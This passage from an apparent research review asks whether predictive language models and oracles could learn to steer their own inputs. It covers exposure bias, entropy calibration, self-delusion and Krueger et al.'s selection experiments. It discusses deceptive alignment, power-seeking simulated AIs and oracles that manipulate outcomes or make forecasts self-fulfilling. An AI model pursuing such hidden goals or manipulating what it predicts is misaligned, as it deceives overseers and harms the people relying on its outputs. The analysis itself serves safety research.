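The usual reply is that users can choose the character. Much of *Conditioning Predictive Models* is about doing this by giving the model a context that implies a careful, well-meaning human author. This gets harder as users ask for more advanced work. A good predictor would attribute an ordinary research paper to a human, but it would infer that an AI wrote a paper no group of people could have produced, and that AI might have harmful aims. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider asking only for work that very capable people could have done. Taking many samples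 also adds to the risk. If each sample independently has a probability $p$ of coming from a simulated deceptive AI, users should expect to get one after about $1/p$ samples.

Choosing a harmless character also helps only if the model behind the character has no harmful aims of its own.

### Predictors with the same training loss

The training loss depends only on what a model predicts after the prefixes in the corpus. Suppose every text in the two-token language from the previous section begins with A. One predictor always gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the next token. Another does the same after A, but after B, which never occurs in the corpus, it gives 0 a probability of 0.9. Both have a loss of 1.733 nats, so training on this corpus could not favour either one. If someone starts a text with B, the second predictor produces 0, the easy continuation, nine times out of ten.

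This example shows that a low training loss doesn't rule out steering, but the example gives no reason to expect steering. A third predictor that gives 0 a probability of 0.1 after B, and so steers towards the harder continuation, fits the corpus equally well. A real network's behaviour after an unfamiliar prefix depends on how it generalises from familiar ones.

Rubi and Johannes discuss several ways that oracles that do equally well on historical data could differ once their answers have effects. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer would score best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total inaccuracy would score best if people stopped asking. Another might act to make its past forecasts come true. On historical data, an oracle's answers don't affect later questions or outcomes, so all of these oracles behave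 like an honest one.

Their main reason for optimism is that reporting beliefs is simpler than maximising expected score. Suppose that a forecast of 80% for A and 20% for B would be accurate if published, and so would a forecast of 30% for A and 70% for B. An oracle that maximises its expected score would give the first, because its expected log loss is 0.50 nats instead of 0.61. An oracle that reports the probabilities it believes could give either. Both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser also has to work out which report would score best. With a proper scoring rule and an outcome the forecast can't affect, the honest report always scores best in expectation, so training does not reward a network for using capacity on the extra calculation.

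A model that steers its own future context needs the next-token probabilities, an estimate of how easy the text after each token would be to predict, and a way to trade one off against the other. Any such trade raises the loss on the corpus, so the model also has to recognise when it is writing its own context and steer only then. That seems a lot for a network to learn when none of it improves its predictions.

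But a steering model wouldn't necessarily need a separate rule for generation, though it would have to distinguish generation from training. If it chose outputs to minimize its total loss, it would make honest predictions in training, where its outputs don't affect its inputs, and steer in generation, where they do. The argument from simplicity is a conjecture about which networks gradient descent tends to find, so it needs checking against real models.

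In a comment on the post by Rubi and Johannes, one reader asked why they spent so long on oracles that care about future predictions, when oracles would obviously be myopic by default. The reply was that myopia was more likely than not, but that no gradient pushed towards it and nobody could yet guarantee it or test for it. The claim about gradients is too strong for language models on their training corpus, where the loss penalises a model for giving up accuracy on the next token to get an easier context. The claim does hold for situations in which the model's outputs have effects, because pretraining contains no such situations.

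Caring only about the current prediction is not a complete safeguard, because a model that does so might still steer. Hubinger and colleagues consider a predictor that is unsure which prediction in a chain it is making. It might choose early outputs that make later predictions easier, because the one it cares about could be one of the later ones. Rubi and Johannes raise a similar possibility for an oracle that regards its choices as linked to those of its copies. Both scenarios require a model that reasons about its own identity, which is far from how a simple next-token predictor works.

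A model can care only about the near future without being consequence-blind. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) considers "myopic fitness-seekers", models that care only about doing well in ways people can verify soon after the model answers. Such a model ignores the distant future but cares how its answer will score, which is a consequence of the answer.

### What the trained model pursues

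A training objective determines which behaviour training reinforces, but not what the resulting model aims for, if it aims for anything. Researchers call the match between the objective and the model's aims inner alignment. The failure that worries them most is deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other goal and predicts well during training only because that serves the goal. Such a model could have a very low pretraining loss and still have none of the safety that consequence-blindness is supposed to provide.

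Hubinger and colleagues list several things that a very capable language model might be internally. It might be a plain predictor of the text that people collect from the world, an agent that wants accurate predictions over the long run and would steer when it could, or a deceptive agent that wants power. They think training is more likely to produce a plain predictor than to produce most other kinds of aligned AI, again on grounds of simplicity.

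Deceptive alignment could win out when the training goal takes a lot of information to specify, even in a model that already represents a great deal about the world. "Satisfy human preferences" is such a goal because human preferences are complicated. A network might need less information to encode a simple goal of its own and infer what its trainers want whenever necessary. "Predict the next token" takes very little information beyond the world knowledge that good text prediction already requires, so a deceptive model would be almost no simpler. Deception also requires a model to have information about its own situation and goals about the future. Pretraining gives it little incentive to learn about its situation, at least at first, and no direct incentive to develop goals about the future.

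Hubinger and colleagues see two problems with this argument too. First, a predictor also has to represent how people collected its data, and extend that to unfamiliar cases, such as a future with nobody left to collect any. An exact rule for this takes some information to specify, and "do whatever gains the most power" might be a shorter rule that leads to the same predictions in training. They suggest that developers could reduce this risk by collecting data in as simple a way as possible. Second, predicting people requires the ability to plan, since people plan. Gradient descent might later turn that ability into planning by the model itself, which they consider especially likely if developers go on to use reinforcement learning.

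Others doubt that a very good predictor could remain only a predictor. The online post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses actions based on their expected results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, many researchers similarly believe that predicting the answers to hard planning problems requires fundamentally non-myopic thinking. One objection to the first post is that its examples start with an advanced agent in a box, whereas people make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating.

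The objection describes pretraining well, but it doesn't settle what the fitted model contains. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a competent predictor to do some planning, at least to decide which parts of the world to model in detail. This kind of planning affects only what happens inside the network. They worry that a model could come to treat the outside world as another resource for making predictions, and they doubt that its behaviour would reveal this in advance, so they would like interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to confirm that a model is a plain predictor.

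More recently, Hudson summarised how a predictor might come to exploit its influence even though no training gradient passes through the effects of its predictions. The model might search over possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score. It might generalise badly from historical data to settings where it has influence. Developers might build it by some method other than gradient descent, or selection among models might favour those that use their influence.

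Hudson's own solution, which doesn't require predictors to be consequence-blind, has two or more of them forecast the outcome of each available action. A decision-maker then picks an action based on their forecasts. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Pushing the decision-maker towards a more predictable outcome gives no predictor an advantage, because it raises everyone's accuracy. In toy experiments, this training could also remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned, and it worked faster and more thoroughly than taking away the incentive.

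## What happens when a pretrained model reads its own output

Generation is the first setting in which a pretrained model could steer its future context, because its own output becomes its context. If it steered towards contexts that make the next token easy to predict, its text should get more predictable as it gets longer. In the base models researchers have measured, the text gets less predictable on average, mainly because small errors accumulate.

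### Exposure bias

Exposure bias, the mismatch between true prefixes in training and self-written prefixes in generation, can be written as a difference between two losses. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, do this for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Let $d_T$ be the distribution of prefixes that the teacher writes and $d_\theta$ the distribution of prefixes that the student writes. If $\ell(s)$ measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's after prefix $s$, then

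$$\text{EB} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\theta}[\ell(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_T}[\ell(s)]$$

The first term is the student's error on its own prefixes, and the second is its error on the kind of prefix it learned from. For a pretrained model, human writers take the teacher's place, but nobody can then calculate $\ell$ exactly because the true probabilities of human text are unknown.

Some wrong tokens do much more damage than others. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign can ruin a derivation, while writing "great" instead of "excellent" in a conversation usually changes nothing. Wang and colleagues call the first kind of position a bridge and the second a garden. To tell them apart, they imagine forcing a particular token at one prefix while the teacher writes everything else, and calculate how much the student's average loss rises. They then divide that increase by the probability that the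 teacher reaches the prefix to get the token's sensitivity.

This sensitivity is a later loss caused by an earlier token. The credit term in the gradient of $J$ would assign that kind of loss to the token that caused it, but training on text the teacher wrote never does.

Exposure bias can also fall while the training loss gets worse. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues distilled a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights into student models with 3 billion. Some students learned only from the teacher's full distributions, and others learned from a mixture of those distributions and single tokens sampled from them. The students trained on the mixture matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's prefixes but scored better on benchmarks, because the mixture reduced exposure bias by more than it increased training error. A model's loss on text it didn't write therefore doesn't fully predict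 how well it continues its own text.

### How a small error grows

The standard analysis of accumulating errors comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies the recorded actions of an expert, such as a driver, and then has to act by itself. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is teacher forcing with actions in place of tokens, since it trains the learner to predict the expert's next action from the recorded situation.

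Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token while its prefix is still free of mistakes, and that everything after the first mistake is wrong. The expected number of wrong tokens in a text of length $T$ is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \le \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each token, and every token after the first mistake is also wrong, a 1,000-token text will contain 48 wrong tokens on average. With the prefix corrected after every token, as in teacher forcing, the average would be 0.1. Without correction, doubling the length to 2,000 tokens raises the average to 187, almost four times as many.

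Ross and Bagnell proved the general version of this quadratic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates it in terms of the number of steps, $H$, and the most that a whole run can gain or lose, $R$. A learner that disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps in the expert's recordings can do worse than the expert by up to about $RH\varepsilon$. If the learner can lose up to one point at every step, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound is $H^2\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell also found environments with only three states that reach this bound. The gap is smaller when the learner can recover from its mistakes.

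Foster and colleagues then show that the quadratic growth depends partly on the loss. The older analysis counts wrong steps, whereas language models train on log loss, which scores the probability of the whole sequence. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the relevant quantity is the probability $\rho$ that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. The learner does as well as the expert in a run without a departure and at most $R$ worse in a run with one, so its expected shortfall is at most $R\rho$. The learner's run and the expert's run are identical up to the first departure, so $\rho$ is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. Switching from the expert's prefixes to the learner's own therefore doesn't increase $\rho$.

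After training with log loss on $n$ recordings, the bound is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In this formula $J$ stands for expected reward, $\pi^*$ for the expert, $\hat\pi$ for the learner and $|\Pi|$ for the number of policies the learner could have ended up with. The length of the run enters only through $R$, so the extra cost grows linearly with length and no longer quadratically. The result assumes that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly. It also needs the learner to use the same weights at every step, as a transformer does, because otherwise $|\Pi|$ grows with the length.

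Human writers are not deterministic experts, though, since a prefix like "So long and thanks for" has several good continuations. With a random expert, the number of recordings needed in the worst case again grows with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues prove that this remains true even if the learner can ask the expert for advice in situations the learner has reached by itself, so unfamiliar prefixes alone cannot be the cause. Random behaviour is also harder to learn from a limited number of examples. Foster and colleagues also ran small experiments on text generation, in which the quality of the imitation was largely independent of length, although they describe these results as more nuanced than their theory.

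A more basic limitation for the question of steering is that these bounds limit the size of the drift without giving its direction. They apply to any cost function, so a text that decays into gibberish and one that decays into monotony can count as equally bad.

### Entropy during generation

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, introduced a measure that does have a direction. A model is entropy calibrated if its average surprise at its own samples equals its average log loss on human text:

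$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[-\ln p_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[-\ln p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The left side is the objective $J$ from the earlier comparison, and the right side is the pretraining loss $L$. A perfect model is calibrated, because its samples have the same distribution as human text.

Braverman and colleagues also proved a bound on how far an imperfect model can drift. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) gives this bound in the following form. If a model's predictions diverge from human text by $\varepsilon$, its entropy at step $t$ differs from its log loss by at most $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ nats, the bound is 0.11 nats at the first token and 1.01 at the hundredth. The gap could be positive or negative, so experiments have to determine its sign.

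Cao and colleagues measured it in base models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), ranging from 410 million to 72 billion weights. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, short stories written for an online forum, and solutions to programming problems. It received the first 128 tokens of a human-written text, along with the story prompt or programming problem if there was one, and wrote up to 1,024 tokens. Cao and colleagues compared the model's entropy at each step of its own text with its log loss at the same position in the human text, using 5,000 examples for each dataset.

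As the texts went on, the log loss stayed flat or fell slightly while the entropy of the models' own text rose, so the gap between them kept widening. Cao and colleagues generated the text with the ordinary weights but scored it with weights rounded to four bits, which may have inflated the entropies somewhat. Rounding alone doesn't obviously explain a gap that grows with length and behaves differently for stories and code.

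Larger models had only slightly lower calibration error on the Wikipedia articles and the stories. Fitting a power law to error against model size gives an exponent of about -0.05 for text and -0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large would have about 11% less error on text and 50% less on code. The newer model families did better than the older ones.

| Dataset | Exponent predicted by the toy model | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
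|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.09 | about 0.0 | about -0.13 |
| Stories | -0.10 | about 0.0 | about -0.13 |
| Programming solutions | -0.33 | about -0.2 | about -0.35 |

The predictions come from a toy model of how generation goes wrong. Its training data consist of $m$ separate tokens, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. The model writes normally until it happens to produce a token that it saw only once in training. From then on it is derailed, and its entropy is higher by a constant $C$. If the probability of derailing at each step is a small number $q$, the expected entropy at step $t$ is about

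$$H_t \approx H_0 + q\,t\,C$$

where $H_0$ is the normal entropy. Added up over a whole text, the excess is quadratic in its length, as in Ross and Bagnell's worst case.

More training data makes $q$ smaller, but only in proportion to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. In ordinary prose, a larger corpus keeps bringing in new words that occur only once, so $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero. Code has fewer rare tokens, and its $\alpha$ is around 1.5. The toy model leaves out nearly everything about language, and three datasets are few for testing it, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Still, it shows that ordinary prediction errors are enough to explain rising entropy.

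Their sample texts with high entropy, between 4.9 and 7.6 nats per token, are incoherent, and the worst is a string of broken web code. Those around 2.5 nats read like ordinary encyclopaedia prose. Those below 1 nat are mostly repetitive or copied from the training data. One of these, at 0.55 nats, is a numbered list of tropical storms.

### What steering would look like

A model that steered towards easy contexts should show the opposite drift. In the two-token language, the model that gave 0 a probability of 0.9 had an entropy (its average log loss on its own texts) far below its log loss on real texts. In longer texts, a steering model could move to an easier context at each step, so its entropy should fall further below its log loss as it writes.

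Cao and colleagues found that entropy was above log loss and rising. This is good evidence against strong steering in these base models when they sample from their own unmodified probabilities. It doesn't rule out weak steering, because a model could slightly favour easy contexts while its accumulating mistakes raise its entropy faster than the steering lowers it. Steering that occurs in only a few of the 5,000 texts might also not show up in the average. A later section discusses whether models behave differently when they recognise a text as their own.

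Entropy below log loss wouldn't prove steering either. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to values between 0.95 and 0.8, the models' entropy fell and their log loss on human text rose. Steering would also trade accuracy for predictability, but temperature is applied one token at a time, without regard to what each token leads to. Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss in most of the models. The exception was Llama 3, and Cao and colleagues suspect that a technical fault affected its results.

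### Correcting entropy without rewarding steering

Lowering the temperature makes generation more stable but costs accuracy. Cao and colleagues ask whether a model could become calibrated without that cost, and their answer looks a great deal like steering. They adjust each token's probability according to how uncertain the model would be about everything after it:

$$\tilde p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \exp\left\{(1+\alpha_t)\ln \hat p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \alpha_t\, H(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t})\right\}$$

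Here $\hat p$ is the original model, and $H$ is the future entropy, the expected surprise over the rest of the text if $y_t$ comes next. The $\alpha_t$ are adjustable weights, unrelated to the word-frequency exponent above. When $\alpha_t$ is positive, tokens that lead to uncertain continuations become less probable.

The procedure chooses the $\alpha_t$ that minimises log loss on human text, given human-written prefixes. Setting $\alpha_t$ to zero is always an option and leaves the model unchanged, so the best choice can never have a higher expected log loss than the original model. If the model already gives hard and easy continuations the correct probabilities, any nonzero value would make its predictions worse.

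In the two-token language, where the true probability of 0 is 0.5, the future entropy is zero after 0 and $\ln 8$ after 1. The table gives the best adjustment for models that start with different probabilities for 0.

| Model's probability for 0 | Log loss on real texts | Entropy of own texts | Best $\alpha_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.820 | 2.066 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.733 | 1.733 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.820 | 1.235 | -0.29 |

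The model in the top row writes hard texts too often, so its entropy is above its log loss, as in the experiments. A positive $\alpha_1$ moves it towards the easy token and stops exactly at 0.5. The model in the bottom row already favours the easy token, so the same procedure gives it a negative $\alpha_1$, which makes the harder token more probable. A correction towards easy text is therefore warranted only when the model initially wrote hard texts too often. After the adjustment, all three models have a log loss and an entropy of 1.733 nats.

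In general, the best $\alpha_t$ makes two averages over human prefixes equal. Both average the same sum, which is the original model's surprisal at the next token plus the entropy of the future that would follow that token. One average uses the tokens people wrote, and the other uses tokens sampled from the adjusted model. The two would differ if the adjusted model's tokens had lower future entropy on average than people's tokens, without higher surprisal.

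A derivation in the paper's appendix counts against reading this as a mere correction. Cao and colleagues derive the same formula from reinforcement learning, with the log probability that the original model gives to a whole response as the reward. Maximising that reward means writing text that the original model predicts well, and a penalty for moving away from the original model keeps the adjusted model from always writing the same text. On this derivation, the adjusted model is the solution to a problem that explicitly rewards steering.

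The two derivations share a formula but set its strength differently. The reinforcement learning version fixes the strength in advance, and any positive value favours easy text whether or not human text supports it. With $\alpha_1$ fixed at 1, the two-token model that began by giving 0 the correct probability of 0.5 would move to 0.89, and its log loss would rise from 1.733 to 2.197 nats. When the strength is fitted to human text instead, the model keeps the probability at 0.5.

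The fitting also assigns no credit to earlier tokens based on later context. Each $\alpha_t$ affects only the log loss at its own position, and the prefixes at later positions are still human-written. The procedure samples continuations from the model, but only to estimate future entropy. It uses that estimate like any other feature that might improve a prediction, and pretraining already rewards this kind of lookahead.

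The guarantee of calibration, unlike the guarantee about log loss, depends on how well the future entropies can be predicted. If every predictor is off by at most $\delta$ on average and the fitting stops when the slope of the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of zero, the remaining calibration error over $T$ tokens is at most

$$2T\delta + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\alpha_t)\varepsilon$$

Cao and colleagues consider the procedure impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step. Its safety would also depend on how people used it, since a developer with good predictors of future entropy could set $\alpha_t$ by hand to deliberately steer the model toward tidier text.

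### Repetition loops

Ordinary prediction is enough to make a model write the same sentence over and over. These loops are most familiar from greedy decoding and low temperatures. They might seem deliberate because the repeated text is extremely easy to predict.

Text that has just repeated a sentence several times is likely to repeat it again, since it is probably a chorus, a chant or a table. Suppose such passages in human text repeat the sentence 90% of the time and move on 10% of the time, and a model has learned exactly these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the chance of 20 more repetitions in a row is 12%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of each repetition to 98.8% and the chance of 20 in a row to 78%, while greedy decoding repeats the sentence indefinitely.

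The model makes the same correct predictions in all three cases, and only the rule that turns them into text differs. In practice, each repetition also makes the next one more probable, so the model can get stuck repeating even a sentence that it was initially unlikely to repeat.

Loops can also occur at a temperature of 1, and an accurate model should produce some of them. The list of tropical storms is repetitive because Wikipedia's articles on hurricane seasons contain lists like it, and a model that never wrote such lists would predict Wikipedia badly. To find steering here, one would have to look at the point where the repetition begins. A steering model would give the first repeated token a higher probability than human text justifies, and would do so because the text that follows is easy to predict.

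### Self-delusion

A model can also grow too confident by treating its own output as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion.

The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. The records don't state where the prize is until the expert has opened a box. Asked to choose, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2, which is the best anyone could do without more information. Suppose it samples box 1. In the records, whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was in it, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is still 1/2, because the model picked the box at random.

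The two inferences differ in one factor. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize and $a$ the chosen box. If the expert made the choice, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

If the model made the choice without knowing $\theta$, the choice carries no information about it, and the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ should drop out:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

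In the theory of causality, the notation $\text{do}(a)$ marks an action imposed from outside the process that produced the data. The tokens in an ordinary language model's context carry no such mark, so they look the same whoever wrote them.

Ortega and colleagues also give an example with five slot machines in which the effect can override direct evidence. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates this expert starts by giving each machine a 0.2 probability of being the best. Suppose it picks machine 3 and wins nothing.

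A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is a bad one, so the model's belief in machine 3 should fall to $0.25/(0.25 + 4 \times 0.75)$, or 0.077. But if the model treats its own pick as the expert's, the pick multiplies the odds on machine 3 by six. This outweighs the loss, and the belief rises to 0.33 instead. The error grows with every further loss on the same machine.

| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Belief that it is best, reading the picks as the expert's | Correct belief |
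|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.009 |

After three losses, the model would choose machine 3 again with a probability of 0.43, up from 0.2 at the start. Ortega and colleagues simulated two models for three runs each, with 20 rounds per run and machine 1 as the best. The first model read its own picks as the expert's. In one run it chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times, in another it settled on machine 2, and in the third it happened to find machine 1. The second model didn't treat its own picks as evidence, and it ended up mostly on machine 1 in all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculated rise from 0.2 to 0.43 doesn't depend on them.

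In language, the hidden variable is whatever the writer knew or intended. Someone who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu. Once a model has sampled that sentence as a guess, it may continue as someone who has seen the menu would, and defend the guess if a customer disagrees. The effect is largest when the context is ambiguous, and small when the rest of the context already settles the matter.

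Better prediction cures exposure bias but not self-delusion. A model that matched the expert's recorded behaviour perfectly would still, after picking a box at random, predict with certainty that the box held the prize. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which an expert shows what they would have done after the model's own actions. This remedy belongs with the fine-tuning methods discussed later.

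It also differs from steering, though both can make a model's behaviour repetitive and confident. The model in the box example gives each box a probability of 1/2 and doesn't favour either one for what would follow. Its certainty also doesn't make the next observation easier to predict. If the model writes the whole story itself, it always writes that the box held a prize, as in the records. If someone opens a real box, half the time it holds a frog, which the model had given a probability of zero.

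## How selection among models can bring the incentive back

The gradient argument covers only the changes that gradient descent makes to one model at a time. Developers also compare models and keep the ones that score best. If a model's outputs affect the data behind its score, this selection can favour steering even when no gradient does. Krueger and colleagues showed this with very small learners.

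### Absent, hidden and revealed incentives

Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system's behaviour changes its own later inputs. It can be harmless or even the purpose of the system. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts. The shift becomes a problem when designers want a system to predict better, but it makes its inputs easier to predict instead.

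Krueger and colleagues distinguish changes in which inputs a model receives (covariate shift) from changes in the right answer for a given input (concept shift). A news site causes covariate shift if it drives away moderate readers, and concept shift if it changes what its remaining readers click on. A language model that steers its context causes covariate shift, because it changes which prefixes it receives but not how human text continues after each one.

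An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and absent otherwise. A present incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues an incentive if it shows the behaviour, and it may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive because it has too little capacity or data. For example, memorising the answers to a test would raise a learner's score, but this incentive is hidden because researchers keep the test set away from the learner.

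During pretraining on a fixed corpus, a model has no incentive to steer. If its outputs affect its later data, the incentive exists as long as some inputs are easier than others, and the training method can at best hide it. Hiding the incentive is weaker protection than not having it, because changing the training method can reveal it even if the loss function stays the same.

In a large system, it is hard to tell a hidden incentive from a revealed one that the learner was too weak to pursue. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

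### Predicting two numbers

In the supervised test, the learner receives no input and predicts two numbers at every step, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both numbers vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$, the next $y_1$ is exactly zero.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for $y_2$ has an expected error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the other. This second learner is steering, because it accepts a larger error on $y_2$ to make the later number easier to predict.

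Plain gradient descent passes this test. The expected error on $y_2$ has a slope of $2\hat y_2$ with respect to the prediction $\hat y_2$, so gradient descent lowers any prediction above zero. The gradient contains no term for the learner's effect on the variance of $y_1$.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, including their weights. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner kept the same loss function as before, and its score was its loss at the last step of the interval.

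With large populations, the learners often failed. A learner whose prediction for $y_2$ happens to be above 0.5 tends to have a lower loss one step later, so the method is more likely to copy it. Gradient descent still lowers that prediction, but the copying can outpace it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against the past

The other test uses reinforcement learning in a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this variant, the learner's opponent is its own previous action.

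| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | -1/2 | -1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. A learner that always defects gets -1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The learner's discount factor is zero, so its training counts only the current reward. The designers want it to ignore the future, so it passes the test by defecting and fails by mostly cooperating.

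If the learner cooperates with probability $p$ in every round, its long-run average reward is $(p-1)/2$, which rises with $p$. With the previous action held fixed, the current reward falls by 1/2 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. Training on the current reward alone therefore pushes $p$ down, which lowers the long-run average. The third objective in the two-token example behaved the same way when the gradient ignored the model's effect on its context.

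Plain policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probability of an action according to the reward it earned, almost never failed, but many learners failed under population-based training. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, which give population-based training more chances to copy that learner.

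One explanation is that the added layer of training looks further ahead. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient loop that maximised the total reward over the last $T$ rounds. Cooperation then appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with $T = 1, when each score covers only one round. Krueger and colleagues explain how with an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. If one of them switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and the method replaces another learner with a copy of it. In the next round, the new copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns -1/2 because it is now playing against its own defection from the previous round.

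A round later, both defectors earn -1/2, which is less than the three cooperators earn, so the method starts to replace them with cooperators. By the seventh round, all five learners are cooperating and earning 0 again. Selection on current reward favours cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward is usually higher.

### Cooperation without selection

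The same correlation can mislead a single learner even without selection. Q-learning estimates how much each action is worth and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of zero, the estimate in this test is the average reward that has followed the action. Krueger and colleagues had the learner take a random action 10% of the time so that it kept trying both.

If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating -1/2, so the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats its previous action mostly gets -1/2 for defecting after a defection and 0 for cooperating after a cooperation, so cooperating looks better.

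While the learner is mostly cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises its estimate for defecting. When that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner switches to defecting. It then earns -1/2 repeatedly, which lowers the estimate for defecting. The estimate for cooperating hardly changes because the learner rarely cooperates, so it is soon the higher of the two again. In the failing runs, both estimates stayed close together, at around -0.07.

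In 3 of 5 runs, the learner settled at 80 to 90% cooperation. To get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to give the learner one artificial memory of earning -1/2 for defecting and set its previous action to cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect, and even with one, it failed to do so in only 10 of 30 runs overall. These failures lasted when the runs continued for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, although nobody has proved that they are permanent.

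*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) reports similar cycles between two Q-learners playing each other. Each player has two dollars and can keep them or put them in a shared pool, which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. A player always earns more by keeping the money. The learners had no memory of earlier moves, so neither could punish the other for keeping the money, yet they cooperated much of the time when $g$ was large.

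In a simplified continuous-time version where both learners start with the same estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that cooperation can persist if the share of random actions is below

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

For $g = 1.8$ this is 67%, far more than the 10% or less usual in practice. They attribute the cycles to learners being slow to update their estimate of whichever action they rarely take, and show that algorithms that update every action's estimate at the same speed avoid the cycles. In the simulations, their learners had a discount factor of 0.9 and faced a real opponent, so this is an analogy to the unit test rather than a replication. It still supports the explanation that cooperation can come from estimation errors without planning.

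Self-delusion also makes a learner misread its own actions, but in that case the action carries no information. Here, the current action is evidence about the previous one, but choosing a different action now can't change what the learner has already done.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. When a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Since population-based training ranks the learners against each other, helping the next one lowers the cooperator's chance of survival. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns during that interval to an environment it has influenced. Teacher forcing similarly separates a model from the effects of its outputs.

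Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to almost the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of 10 with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learners came to cooperate most of the time.

The remedy failed in a more complicated environment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. The user's interest in the top article's topic then goes up, and that type of user becomes more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them. The audience therefore changes under any recommender, and the experiment measured whether selection makes it change more.

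Krueger and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks to predict the clicks. In the version with selection, they replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. They tuned no settings, so the copying was the only difference. Over 20 trials, selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and moved the interests further overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

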